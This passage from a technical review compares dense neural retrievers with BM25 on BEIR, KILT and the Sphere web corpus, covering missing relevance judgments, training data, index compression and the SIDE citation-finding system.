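| Natural Questions | both | 37.6 | 21.0 | 73.8 | 30.7 |
| MS MARCO | MS MARCO | 47.1 | 33.5 | 70.0 | 37.4 |
| BM25 | – | 62.2 | 29.7 | 73.8 | 42.2 |

The training questions mattered more than the Wikipedia text. Replacing the Wikipedia text with web passages lowered the average by 4 points, and replacing the questions while keeping the web passages raised it by 8 points.

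Ren and colleagues did not train on MS MARCO questions with Wikipedia passages, so the comparison is incomplete. They suspect that answers annotated in Wikipedia match other text poorly, so the web passages may also have had bad labels. But the training questions make a large difference even when all the passages come from Wikipedia. The average is 23.3 with questions from HotpotQA and 31.4 with questions from SearchQA, a set of quiz-show clues.

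MS MARCO also has more than eight times as many training questions as Natural Questions, but quantity does not explain its advantage. When Ren and colleagues drew about 50,000 questions from each dataset, the models averaged 37.2 with MS MARCO and 29.2 with Natural Questions. Using all 500,000 MS MARCO questions added only 2.4 points. Very small training sets did hurt performance, and the average was 19.4 with 5,000 questions from Natural Questions.

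A better training method can also make up for unfamiliar passages. On MS MARCO's web passages, DPR-Multi (QA) scores 0.177 in nDCG at 10 against BM25's 0.228. RocketQAv2, trained only on Natural Questions and Wikipedia, beats BM25 on MS MARCO, with an MRR at 10 of 22.4 against 18.7. It also slightly outscores BM25 on Quora, so training on Natural Questions does not by itself explain DPR's very low score there. Over the six targets, however, RocketQAv2 averages 33.2 against BM25's 42.2, and BM25 is ahead on four.

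Ren and colleagues found no sign that dense retrieval loses more than BM25 as a collection grows. They used the second version of MS MARCO, which has 138 million passages. When they searched the whole collection instead of a 1% sample, BM25's MRR at 10 fell from 31.3 to 6.4, while that of a dense model trained on the same dataset's questions fell from 61.7 to 20.6. They suggest that Reimers and Gurevych's use of synthetic text explains their different conclusion. That can be only part of the reason, since some of Reimers and Gurevych's models also lost more than BM25 among real passages.

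### Questions, keywords and statements

Ren and colleagues also sorted the queries by their opening word, which shows how narrow Natural Questions is. "Who" and "when" questions make up 61.4% of it, but only 6.6% of MS MARCO. Queries that they call declarative make up 10.6% of Natural Questions and 26.3% of MS MARCO. Among the test sets, declarative queries make up 100% of SciFact, 98.8% of SCIDOCS and 98.2% of ArguAna.

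"Declarative" here covers every query that does not begin with a question word or a verb such as "is" or "does", so it includes search keywords and paper titles as well as full statements. The 26.3% of MS MARCO queries labeled declarative are therefore not necessarily claims.

Training on a mix of query types similar to the test set's seems to help. The model trained on SearchQA, where 98.9% of queries are declarative, scores 44.1 on SciFact. A model trained on another version of Natural Questions, with the same Wikipedia passages, scores 29.8. But the model trained on HotpotQA, where 49.2% of queries are declarative, scores only 34.6, while the one trained on the main version of Natural Questions scores 41.2. Even the SearchQA model is 18 points behind BM25.

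Ren and colleagues conclude that a balanced mix of query types improves transfer, and cite MS MARCO as the example. But the two main datasets score almost the same on their measure of balance, at 1.664 for MS MARCO and 1.648 for Natural Questions. Shared vocabulary may matter more, since for most targets, models did better when the frequent words in their training queries overlapped more with those in the test queries.

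### Writing training questions for a new collection

In BEIR, Thakur and colleagues tested a method called GenQ, which generates suitable training questions. They trained T5, a text-generating model, to write the question that an MS MARCO passage answers. T5 then wrote five questions per document for up to 100,000 documents in each new collection. The researchers trained TAS-B further on these question-document pairs, producing a separate model for every dataset.

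| | BM25 | TAS-B | GenQ | GPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 0.656 | 0.481 | 0.619 | 0.700 |
| CQADupStack (technical forums) | 0.299 | 0.314 | 0.347 | 0.357 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.236 | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.344 |
| SciFact | 0.665 | 0.643 | 0.644 | 0.674 |
| FEVER | 0.753 | 0.700 | 0.669 | 0.759 |
| Climate-FEVER | 0.213 | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.235 |
| Natural Questions | 0.329 | 0.463 | 0.358 | 0.483 |

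GenQ did better than TAS-B in specialised fields and worse on Wikipedia. One possible reason for the weaker Wikipedia results is the cap of 100,000 documents, which is less than 2% of FEVER's collection. Another is that T5 had learned to write web search questions, which are poor training data for claims. Thakur and colleagues did not test either explanation.

GPL, a later method, adds a reranker that scores how well each generated question fits a passage. The retriever learns from those scores, so badly written questions should harm training less. In the results that Xu and colleagues collected for 14 BEIR datasets, GPL averages 0.477, compared with 0.437 for BM25 and 0.425 for GenQ. GPL also slightly outperforms BM25 on all three fact-checking datasets without training on any human-written claims. Both GPL and GenQ need access to the collection in advance and must be retrained for each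 new one.

### Documents that nobody judged

BEIR's relevance labels may favour word matching. Documents that nobody judged count as wrong, and annotators usually judge only a selection found by existing search systems. Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024), in *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, note that the number of unjudged documents in a system's results depends heavily on how this selection was made. BioASQ's organisers selected candidates by matching terms, and for Signal-1M, BEIR's tweet dataset, seven of the eight selection methods relied on shared words.

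Thakur and colleagues measured the effect of missing judgments on TREC-COVID. They judged the unjudged documents in every system's top ten, 980 query-document pairs, without knowing which system had returned which document.

| | Unjudged results in the top ten | nDCG at 10 before | nDCG at 10 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| DPR-Multi (QA) | 30.6% | 0.332 | 0.445 |
| ANCE | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 |
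| TAS-B | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 |
| ColBERT | 12.4% | 0.677 | 0.735 |
| BM25 and reranker | 1.6% | 0.757 | 0.760 |

The new judgments close about a third of the gap between DPR and BM25. ANCE, which was level with BM25 before, now leads it by nearly 7 points. Missing judgments can change the result of a close comparison, but they only partly explain why DPR trails BM25 on this dataset, which has just 50 queries.

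In a much larger test, the missing judgments had lowered the measured accuracy of BM25 more than that of DPR. Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, collected the top ten results of 25 search systems for 3,657 queries from Natural Questions, MS MARCO and five sets of forum questions. Two copies of a large language model argued for and against each passage's relevance, and people decided the 3.5% of cases where the copies still disagreed. The method was 95.2% accurate on a sample that experts had also labelled. It found 29,824 relevant passages that the original labels had missed, more than four times the number originally marked. The table shows top-10 accuracy, with any passage marked as relevant counting as a hit.

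| | Natural Questions, before | after | MS MARCO, before | after | All seven sets, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| DPR-Multi (QA) | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

DPR still outperforms BM25 on Natural Questions, though by half the margin, and BM25 still does better on MS MARCO. On average, BM25's lead grows from 7 points to 11. This test counted a passage as relevant only if it supported a known answer to the question, so the method does not cover claims and leaves the known gaps in FEVER's annotations unfilled.

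### Short documents in the argument dataset

Besides missing judgments, Touché-2020 has many very short texts, because its collection comes from debating websites, where about a fifth of the entries contain fewer than 20 words. Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models*, found that dense models often return these short entries. For "Should social security be privatized?", one dense model's top result had a fitting title and a body that read only "Pass". More than half of TAS-B's top ten results were texts under 20 words that annotators had rejected or never judged, compared with 0.8% for BM25. DPR has a similar weakness, as it tends to rank nonsense paragraphs highly when their Wikipedia titles fit the question.

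The researchers removed the titles, dropped entries of fewer than 20 words, and then had annotators judge 1,064 more query-document pairs, of which 78% were relevant. TAS-B's nDCG at 10 rose from 0.162 to 0.682. BM25's rose from 0.367 to 0.785, still 7 points ahead of the best of the five neural models tested. Together, these changes halved the gap between TAS-B and BM25.

Part of the remaining deficit may come from how the models handle document length. Repeating a document's text several times should not lower its score. BM25 met this condition in 99.6% of the cases tested, but TAS-B did so in only 35.2%. The similarity function used in training also affects the preference for short texts. In the original BEIR study, Thakur and colleagues trained two models that differed only in this function. The model using cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, preferred shorter documents than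 the model using the inner product. On TREC-COVID, where about 42,000 of the papers have a title but no abstract, the inner-product model scored 15.3 points higher. On most other datasets the cosine model did better.

### Queries that share words with the right document

Even with complete labels, a dataset may favor BM25 because its queries reuse words from the relevant documents. Ren and colleagues calculated the share of each query's words that appear in the document labeled relevant. BM25 did better relative to dense retrieval on datasets where this share was high, such as BioASQ and SciFact, and worse where it was low, as on FiQA. Quora was the exception because its queries and documents are both questions and resemble each other on the surface.

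Ren and colleagues treat the overlap as a bias that may make the comparison unfair. It is a bias if annotators saw only documents found by word matching. But a claim about a particular protein will normally name the protein, and so will the paper that supports or refutes it. In that case the overlap is part of the task, and BM25's advantage would carry over to real use. The overlap figures alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

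A dense model can exploit the overlap by combining its similarity score with BM25's. LaPraDoR, one of the dense retrievers Ren and colleagues compared, multiplies the two scores. This raises its nDCG at 10 from 0.308 to 0.511 on BioASQ and from 0.599 to 0.687 on SciFact, but only from 0.314 to 0.343 on FiQA. The combined score beats BM25 alone on all three.

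## Replacing Wikipedia with 906 million web passages

BEIR's datasets differ from DPR's training data in their queries, documents and collection size, often all at once. *The Web Is Your Oyster* (Piktus, Petroni and colleagues, 2021) kept the queries and changed the corpus. For tasks designed for Wikipedia, including the checking of FEVER claims, it searched for evidence in Sphere, a corpus of 906 million web passages, instead of in 22 million Wikipedia passages. On Sphere, BM25 led to better final answers than two dense retrievers on most of the tasks, although one of the dense retrievers had been trained on claims and the other on web passages. The corpus's size, style and coverage and the type of index all changed together, so it is hard to establish why the dense retrievers did worse.

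### Choosing the web pages

The pages come from Common Crawl, which publishes a snapshot of about three billion web pages every month, many of them of poor quality. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) describes the cleaning method that Sphere relies on. The method first deletes repeated paragraphs, which make up 70% of the text and include many menus and cookie warnings. A classifier then sorts the pages by language. Next, a simple language model trained on Wikipedia predicts each word of a page from the few words before it. The more a page reads like Wikipedia, the lower the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts. CCNet divides each language's pages by perplexity into three equal parts, called head (lowest), middle and tail (highest). Wenzek and colleagues found journalism and other well-written text in the head, and chatty blog comments and jargon-heavy forums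 in the tail.

Sphere is the English head of the August 2019 snapshot, excluding pages whose address contains wikipedia.org. Piktus and colleagues cut the remaining 134 million pages into 906.3 million passages of 100 tokens. Sphere is a mild test of the open web because it leaves out the two thirds of English pages that least resemble the Wikipedia text DPR was trained on.

Sphere still covers subjects that Wikipedia lacks. The Brussels writer Joëlle Sambi Nzeba had no Wikipedia page at the time, but when BM25 searched Sphere for a question about her, the top result was a short biography. The team released its search indexes, and a later system called SIDE used Sphere to look for sources for Wikipedia's claims.

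### The KILT tasks

*KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) tied eleven existing datasets to one copy of Wikipedia from August 1, 2019. Piktus and colleagues used eight of them and left out three whose answers are Wikipedia titles. The last column shows how often a query contains the title of the Wikipedia page that holds its evidence.

| Dataset | Query | Expected output | Queries containing the page title |
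|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | claim | supported or refuted | 83.2% |
| T-REx | subject and relation | name or term | 71.4% |
| zsRE | subject and relation | name or term | 99.1% |
| Natural Questions | Google question | short answer | 36.2% |
| HotpotQA | question that needs two pages | short answer | 66.8% |
| TriviaQA | trivia question | short answer | 67.3% |
| ELI5 | request for an explanation | long answer | 11.6% |
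| Wizard of Wikipedia | conversation so far | next reply | 67.0% |

T-REx and zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) are slot-filling tasks. Each query gives a subject and a relation, such as "Piner Creek" and "mouth of the watercourse", and the system must supply the missing item, Santa Rosa Creek. Both datasets sample Wikidata facts without regard to popularity, so many of their subjects are obscure, like those in EntityQuestions. But FEVER starts from about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, and the other datasets also tend to cover popular subjects.

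KILT's construction favours Wikipedia. Petroni and colleagues looked for each example's original evidence in their copy of Wikipedia and dropped development and test examples whose evidence no longer matched, about 18% on average. Wikipedia therefore contains evidence for every remaining example, but Sphere may not. KILT also has no unanswerable examples, so its FEVER claims are all supported or refuted.

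### A dense retriever trained on claims

*Multi-task Retrieval for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks* (Maillard, Karpukhin and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of the two dense retrievers, a single DPR model trained on eight KILT datasets together, including about 71,000 FEVER claims. Piktus and colleagues call it DPR_MULTI. The name DPR-KILT distinguishes it from DPR-Multi (QA), the model tested in BEIR, which was trained only on question answering.

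Maillard and colleagues also trained a separate model on each dataset and tested it on all the others. They report R-precision, which is the share of a query's R correct pages that appear in the first R results. A query with one correct page therefore scores only if that page ranks first. They computed R-precision for pages and for the exact 100-token passages. The table gives the results for FEVER claims.

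| Retriever, searching Wikipedia | Right page | Right passage |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 50.1 | 40.1 |
| DPR trained on Natural Questions | 68.2 | 14.8 |
| DPR trained on TriviaQA | 70.1 | 10.7 |
| DPR trained on the seven other KILT datasets | 74.1 | 37.1 |
| DPR trained on FEVER | 73.6 | 43.9 |
| DPR-KILT, trained on all eight | 74.7 | 47.0 |
| DPR-KILT with harder negatives | 74.8 | 52.1 |

The models trained only on questions found the right page for a claim more often than BM25, but they rarely ranked the right passage first. Perhaps they matched the subject of the claim to an article but failed to distinguish between its passages. Training on many other tasks closed most of that gap, and adding the FEVER claims put the model seven points ahead of BM25.

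The lead in finding pages seems to conflict with BEIR, where DPR-Multi (QA) scored 25% below BM25 on FEVER. But BEIR's collection contains only Wikipedia introductions, while KILT's contains passages from whole articles, so BM25 has to choose among many more passages that repeat the subject's name. BEIR also gives credit for the first ten results, while KILT's R-precision usually counts only the first.

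The harder negatives in the last row are wrong passages that an earlier version of DPR-KILT had ranked high. Maillard and colleagues collected them only for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where they could exclude correct passages by searching for the answer string. Passage-level accuracy on FEVER claims still improved by five points.

Dense retrieval can do better on Wikipedia than DPR-KILT. According to *Improving Multitask Retrieval by Promoting Task Specialization* (2023), separate retrievers for each dataset beat DPR-KILT at finding the right page on five of the eight datasets, and on all eight with better training.

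### A dense retriever trained on web passages

Piktus and colleagues wanted training examples from Sphere for their second dense retriever, DPR-Web, but nobody had labeled which Sphere passages answer which questions. They therefore searched Sphere for each training question with both BM25 and DPR-KILT, and took the highest-ranked passage containing the answer string from each method's results. Karpukhin and colleagues had used the same rule with BM25 to find positive passages in Wikipedia for TriviaQA.

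Besides these web passages, the training data paired each question with its marked Wikipedia passage twice, once with BM25's hard negatives and once with the negatives used for DPR-KILT. The encoders had already been trained on PAQ's generated questions, whereas DPR-KILT started from plain BERT. Any difference between the two models may therefore come from the web passages, the generated questions, or both.

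The answer-string rule works only for queries with short answers, so the researchers trained DPR-Web on T-REx, zsRE, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. They did not train it on FEVER's claims, so its FEVER result is zero-shot.

All three retrievers pass their results to the same kind of reader, Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD). It encodes the query separately with each of 100 passages, then uses all of them to write an answer or verdict. Piktus and colleagues trained the reader starting from T5-base.

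### Final answers

The table shows the final test scores. For comparison, the first column has the scores Petroni and colleagues report for T5-base trained on each task and answering without passages. The scores are percentages of correct outputs, except for ELI5 and Wizard of Wikipedia, where they measure how much the output's wording overlaps with a reference text.

| | T5-base, no passages | DPR-KILT, Wikipedia | DPR-KILT, Sphere | DPR-Web, Sphere | BM25, Sphere |
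|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 76.30 | 88.99 | 85.74 | 87.43 | 89.19 |
| T-REx | 43.56 | 82.52 | 52.14 | 57.18 | 62.22 |
| zsRE | 9.02 | 71.72 | 28.82 | 36.93 | 44.44 |
| Natural Questions | 19.60 | 49.86 | 45.15 | 48.61 | 46.05 |
| HotpotQA | 12.64 | 36.90 | 27.29 | 31.64 | 34.10 |
| TriviaQA | 18.11 | 71.04 | 67.49 | 73.06 | 78.21 |
| ELI5 | 19.08 | 16.45 | 16.14 | 15.76 | 15.59 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 13.53 | 15.66 | 15.22 | 15.29 | 17.28 |

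Some of the FEVER, T-REx and zsRE scores differ by up to about half a point between versions of the paper, but the systems rank in the same order.

On Sphere, BM25 beats DPR-KILT on every dataset except ELI5, and beats DPR-Web on every dataset except ELI5 and Natural Questions. Queries in those two datasets are the least likely to contain the title of the right page. ELI5 scores are weak evidence of retrieval quality, though, because T5-base without any passages outscores all the systems that search.

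The differences on FEVER look small because a model can guess many verdicts without evidence. T5-base gets 76.3% with no passages, so BM25's passages add about 13 points and DPR-KILT's about 9. DPR-KILT had trained on 71,000 FEVER claims, so this kind of query was familiar to it. DPR-Web had trained on none and still came 1.7 points closer to BM25. So on Sphere, training on claims did not make up for whatever DPR-Web gained from web passages and generated questions.

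The FEVER scores also depend on the reader. One claim is that Michelin Guides have been published for more than a decade. The best Wikipedia system retrieved a passage that supported the claim, with the information that the guides had appeared for more than a century, but its reader returned "refuted". The BM25 system on Sphere found a page with dates from the 1920s and 1930s and returned "supported".

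Web passages most clearly beat Wikipedia on TriviaQA, where BM25 on Sphere scored 78.21 and the team's best Wikipedia system, DPR-Web, scored 72.73. Because trivia sites might print the test questions, Piktus and colleagues removed every retrieved passage that contained its question word for word, and the score hardly changed. One such passage, a list of quiz questions, contained the question but not the answer. The researchers suggest the web does well here because trivia enthusiasts wrote the questions without starting from Wikipedia.

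Although DPR-Web was trained on web passages, it beat DPR-KILT on Wikipedia for all its training datasets except T-REx. On Natural Questions, for example, it scored 51.59 to DPR-KILT's 49.86.

### Answers without evidence

Sphere has no passages labeled as relevant, so Piktus and colleagues could not measure retrieval directly. They first used the usual test of whether the retrieved text contains the answer string, which they call "answer-in-context". DPR-Web often did better than BM25 on this test, but the final answers based on its passages were mostly worse.

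As in DPR's original tests, a passage can count as a hit without providing evidence. For example, a T-REx query may ask for the taxonomic rank of a particular beetle, and the answer is usually "species". A passage on trout farming that contains the word would count as a hit. The researchers therefore added a stricter measure, here called answer-plus-entity, which requires a single passage to contain both the answer and the title of the right Wikipedia page. The table compares both measures for the first 100 passages retrieved for each development question.

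| Sphere, first 100 passages | Answer string: DPR-KILT | DPR-Web | BM25 | Answer plus entity: DPR-KILT | DPR-Web | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 76.16 | 83.84 | 78.92 | 16.16 | 27.26 | 42.74 |
| zsRE | 52.15 | 66.14 | 67.86 | 26.58 | 44.90 | 61.98 |
| Natural Questions | 84.00 | 89.25 | 80.86 | 57.17 | 66.83 | 60.77 |
| HotpotQA | 59.66 | 70.48 | 68.48 | 39.45 | 53.30 | 57.96 |
| TriviaQA | 96.83 | 98.12 | 99.01 | 84.77 | 90.05 | 92.61 |

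On T-REx, DPR-Web finds the answer string more often than BM25 but finds it together with the subject much less often. This stricter measure ranks DPR-Web and BM25 in the same order as the final scores on all five datasets, while the answer string alone gives the wrong order on T-REx and HotpotQA.

The stricter measure can also miss good evidence. For a question about who was playing the 2016 Super Bowl halftime show, one passage from Sphere confirms that Coldplay is the Super Bowl 50 halftime act, but it fails because it doesn't contain the exact title, "Super Bowl 50 halftime show". The measure also favors BM25, which matches the words of the query, because on most datasets the query usually includes the title. The best reason to trust the measure is that it agrees with the final answers, but that agreement covers only five datasets.

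Piktus and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training rule, which counts a passage as right whenever it contains the answer. Under this rule, some of the training positives will be like the trout passage, and the encoders will learn from them. DPR-KILT's scores suggest that this is not the main cause. DPR-KILT never trained on web passages chosen this way, yet its gap between the two measures on T-REx is even wider, 76.2% against 16.2%, and DPR-Web beats it on the stricter measure on every dataset. The noisy web positives may still have limited DPR-Web's gains.

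A more likely source is that DPR-style encoders handle rare names poorly. Both slot-filling datasets contain many obscure subjects, and the dense models fall furthest behind on these. Dense retrievers also tend to favour passages that contain the answer they predict, which would produce the same pattern because such passages pass the string test whatever their subject.

The number of passages given to the reader matters as well. Piktus and colleagues trained separate readers on 1, 5, 20 and 100 passages, with these results on the development questions:

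| Passages read | Retriever | T-REx | zsRE | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPR-Web | 48.5 | 20.7 | 37.8 | 23.0 | 58.9 |
| 1 | BM25 | 47.7 | 16.9 | 21.1 | 22.8 | 50.6 |
| 5 | DPR-Web | 51.8 | 28.0 | 44.5 | 27.4 | 66.6 |
| 5 | BM25 | 53.5 | 27.2 | 32.0 | 28.2 | 67.4 |
| 100 | DPR-Web | 54.8 | 33.4 | 50.3 | 31.8 | 72.6 |
| 100 | BM25 | 59.9 | 39.2 | 45.4 | 34.3 | 77.4 |

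With a single passage, DPR-Web gives better answers than BM25 on all five datasets, though only narrowly on T-REx and HotpotQA. With 100 passages, BM25 does better on four of the five, apparently because the passages below its top result contain more usable evidence.

The two retrievers seem to complement each other, but Piktus and colleagues didn't merge their results. *Re2G* (2022), a paper on a system that combines retrieval, reranking and answer generation, notes that the Sphere system uses either BM25 or DPR, not both, and does not train its retriever and reader together. The closest thing to a combined result is an upper bound of 65.1% on the Natural Questions development set, over ten points more than the Wikipedia system alone. This is the score of a hypothetical system that always picks the better answer from DPR-Web on Wikipedia and BM25 on Sphere. The bound combines two corpora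 as well as two retrievers, and it assumes knowledge of the right answer.

### Copies of Wikipedia

Sphere still contains text from Wikipedia, even though it excludes wikipedia.org. Piktus and colleagues called a web passage wiki-based if it shares at least eight consecutive words with a Wikipedia passage. Almost 46 million passages, about 5% of Sphere, meet this test. That is twice as many passages as the Wikipedia corpus contains, and 46.9% of Wikipedia passages have at least one counterpart in Sphere. The test is crude, because a common title or stock phrase can be eight words long, and in some cases the web page may be the original.

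The cleaning method helps explain the number of copies. It selects pages that read like Wikipedia, which favors copies of Wikipedia. To save memory, it also checks for repeated paragraphs only within blocks of about 3% of a snapshot, so the same copied paragraph can survive in many blocks. A copy with a few altered words is not detected as a repeat even within a block.

The researchers then counted the wiki-based passages among the first 100 results for each query, took the median for each dataset, and averaged the medians over the eight datasets.

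| | All eight datasets (average of medians) | FEVER (median) | Natural Questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 12.1 | 15 | 8 |
| DPR-KILT | 22.6 | 32 | 20 |
| DPR-Web | 24.3 | 29 | 23 |

All three retrievers return more wiki-based passages than the 5% expected by chance. Some of this is justified because the queries come from Wikipedia and its copies often contain the evidence. BM25 has never trained on Wikipedia, so its 12 wiki-based passages roughly indicate how many are due to the queries alone. The dense models return twice as many. A learned preference for Wikipedia's style could easily explain this for DPR-KILT. DPR-Web was meant to learn about the web, but its training data was also skewed toward Wikipedia. An estimated 34% of the training examples found by DPR-KILT and 22% of those found by BM25 included wiki-based passages.

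This tendency to retrieve Wikipedia-based passages does not explain why BM25 won. When Piktus and colleagues filtered out these passages, scores fell in relative terms by an average of 4.1% for DPR-Web and 5.7% for BM25. BM25 had retrieved fewer of them but seems to have depended on them at least as much. Both systems lost about 2% on FEVER, while on zsRE BM25 lost 10.4% and DPR-Web 5.2%. Filtering did not change which of the two retrievers scored higher on any of the eight datasets. BM25 still scored 77.46 on TriviaQA, so little of its lead there over the Wikipedia systems comes from copied text.

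### BM25 on Wikipedia

Piktus and colleagues did not run BM25 on Wikipedia, on the grounds that DPR had repeatedly beaten it there. Their experiment shows that BM25 beats DPR-KILT on Sphere, but not that changing the corpus reverses their ranking. Maillard and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison, and the table gives their passage-level R-precision on Wikipedia for the datasets that both studies used.

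| | BM25 | DPR-KILT | DPR-KILT with harder negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 40.1 | 47.0 | 52.1 |
| T-REx | 51.6 | 53.5 | 61.4 |
| zsRE | 53.0 | 41.7 | 54.1 |
| Natural Questions | 14.2 | 28.8 | 40.1 |
| HotpotQA | 38.4 | 38.4 | 41.0 |
| TriviaQA | 16.2 | 24.6 | 34.2 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 18.4 | 24.1 | 24.6 |

On Wikipedia, DPR-KILT clearly leads BM25 on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. It also leads on FEVER, so the first results on Sphere are a reversal. The two are level on HotpotQA without the harder negatives, and BM25 is 11 points ahead on zsRE. Nearly every zsRE query contains the title of the right page, which makes the task easy for word matching on any corpus.

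Even these figures don't show whether BM25's advantage on Sphere comes from the web passages, because R-precision mostly reflects the first result and the advantage appears only when the reader gets more passages. It might appear on Wikipedia too, as it did when Ma and colleagues compared final answers on TriviaQA. Running BM25 with the FiD reader on Wikipedia would show how much of the advantage is due to the web.

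### An exact index and a compressed one

Piktus and colleagues also indexed the two corpora differently. For Wikipedia, they used a flat index, which compares the question's vector with every stored vector and always finds the closest ones. Sphere's 906 million vectors would take up about 2.8 terabytes at full precision, and comparing each question with all of them would be slow, so the researchers used a compressed index that searches approximately.

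The compression stores each number of a vector in 8 bits instead of 32, which leaves only 256 possible values. The index links each vector to some of its near neighbours in a structure called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). A search starts at one vector, follows links to vectors closer to the question, and stops when no link leads to a closer one. It can miss the best passage if no such path leads there. Both shortcuts affect only the dense retrievers, because BM25 searched Sphere with an ordinary word index.

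Approximate search loses little accuracy on small collections. Lin (2024), in *Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers*, compared exact search with approximate HNSW search for BGE, a recent dense model. HNSW lowered nDCG at 10 by an average of 0.015 on BioASQ, which has 14.9 million documents, and by 0.010 or less on every smaller collection, with no loss on Climate-FEVER's 5.4 million documents. Storing the vectors at lower precision reduced nDCG at 10 by at most 0.009 on six collections of up to 2.7 million documents.

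Sphere has about 60 times as many passages as BioASQ, so these results may not carry over. The difference is smaller for each server, though, because Piktus and colleagues spread the vectors evenly across servers. Every question goes to all of them, and the client merges their results. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Sphere*, a copy of the project's instructions, there are 32 servers, so each searches about 28 million vectors, only twice as many as BioASQ has.

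Rounding the numbers may be more harmful than the approximate search. If the vectors of many biographies are as close together as Sciavolino and colleagues' plot suggests, small rounding errors could blur the differences between names. That would hurt the dense models on obscure subjects, where they fell behind BM25. Piktus and colleagues say their index gives good accuracy, but they report no comparison with exact search. They could have made that comparison on the Wikipedia passages, since that corpus is small enough to search both exactly and with the compressed index.

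DPR-KILT and DPR-Web used the same type of compressed index, but DPR-Web scored 8 points higher on zsRE and nearly 6 points higher on TriviaQA. Training therefore makes a large difference even with compression, and at least part of DPR-KILT's loss on Sphere comes from its training rather than the index.

### Missing facts

Sphere may lack some of the facts needed for KILT. When Sphere replaces Wikipedia, scores drop most in slot filling, where the subjects are often obscure. DPR-KILT falls from 82.5% to 52.1% on T-REx and from 71.7% to 28.8% on zsRE. It falls by 3 to 10 points on FEVER and the three question-answering datasets with short answers. BM25 on Sphere also scores far below the Wikipedia systems on both slot-filling datasets.

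Piktus and colleagues see this as a sign that the web covers popular subjects much better than rare ones. They also report accuracy on Sphere by relation, which is 88.2% for a subject's country and 99.1% for its taxonomic rank, but 37.2% for a place of birth and 4.5% for the occupant of a building. These differences are weak evidence about coverage, because some relations are much easier to guess. For example, a reader model that always answers "species" for taxonomic rank will usually be right without any passage.

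Facts missing from Sphere would explain why scores drop, but not why BM25 drops less than the dense models, since all three retrievers search the same passages. The answer-plus-entity scores show that the dense models also miss evidence that Sphere contains. On T-REx, BM25 finds a passage with both the subject and the answer for 42.7% of queries, compared with 27.3% for DPR-Web, so for at least 15% of queries BM25 found such a passage and DPR-Web did not.

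It is unclear whether the dense models overlook evidence in Sphere because the corpus is so large or because its pages differ from Wikipedia's. Sphere has 41 times as many passages as the Wikipedia corpus, and its text is less uniform. Piktus and colleagues did not test the retrievers on smaller samples of Sphere. If a gap between BM25 and the dense models remained on samples of 22 million passages, the size of the Wikipedia corpus, that would suggest the kind of text matters, and if the gap grew with the sample, that would suggest size matters too.

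## Finding web sources for Wikipedia's own claims

In the Sphere experiments, DPR-KILT had trained on claims paired only with Wikipedia passages, and DPR-Web had trained on web passages, but not with claims. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) presents SIDE, a system that takes a sentence from Wikipedia and searches Sphere for a web page that supports it. SIDE trained on Wikipedia's existing citations, which pair claims with web pages. Its dense retriever still found the cited page less often than BM25.

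Wikipedia's rules call for a source wherever readers are likely to challenge a claim, but editors can't keep up. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) reports that more than 550,000 English articles contained at least one statement tagged "citation needed" in September 2025. SIDE addresses a related problem, sentences whose existing source may not support them. It assumes that the sentence is true, so unlike a system for FEVER, it never has to look for contradicting evidence.

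### Turning a sentence into keywords

For SIDE, a claim is the sentence or clause just before a citation. These claims are messier than FEVER's because they may contain several statements, only one of which comes from the source, and may depend on the surrounding text. For example, the sentence "Golding handed over the leadership role to Fransen in November 2016" doesn't name the party, Britain First. When Petroni and colleagues checked 30 sentences by hand, about a third contained a pronoun or similar reference that a reader had to resolve to understand the claim.

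This is awkward for BM25, which gives weight to every word in its query. More context adds the missing names but also many irrelevant words. In trials without a query writer, BM25 did best with only the article's title and the sentence before the citation.

SIDE therefore adds a model that writes a short keyword query from the article title, the section title and the sentences before the citation. Petroni and colleagues trained it to reproduce the title of the web page that Wikipedia cites, which is likely to share words with the page. SIDE adds the article title and the sentence with the citation to this query, then searches with BM25.

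The idea comes from *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2020), which introduced GAR. Its model takes a question and generates a likely answer, a sentence containing it, and the title of a passage that might hold it. For the question about the bad guy in *Lord of the Rings*, a good guess would add "Sauron" to the query, and BM25 could then find a passage that says "villain" instead of "bad guy". With these additions, BM25 nearly matched DPR on Natural Questions when each returned at least 100 passages, and beat it on TriviaQA when each returned at least five.

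*Expand, Rerank, and Retrieve* (2023) points out two weaknesses of GAR. The model learns from example texts without feedback on whether its queries help BM25, and it trains only on questions like those in the test. SIDE's query writer shares the first weakness. The second doesn't show in SIDE's results because its training and test claims both come from Wikipedia. *DeepRetrieval* (2025) addresses the first by rewarding the query writer for good search results, with either BM25 or a dense retriever. It also found that queries rewritten by ordinary language models could make a dense retriever worse, because they no longer resembled the queries in the retriever's training data.

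### Training a dense retriever on citations

SIDE's dense retriever is a DPR model whose query encoder takes the text around the citation as input. Training DPR requires a known correct passage, but a citation points to a whole web page. The answer-string rule used for DPR-Web doesn't work for claims, so Petroni and colleagues treated the correct passage as an unknown and used expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. In general, the current model estimates which passage of the cited page contains the evidence, and training then adjusts the model as if that estimate were correct.

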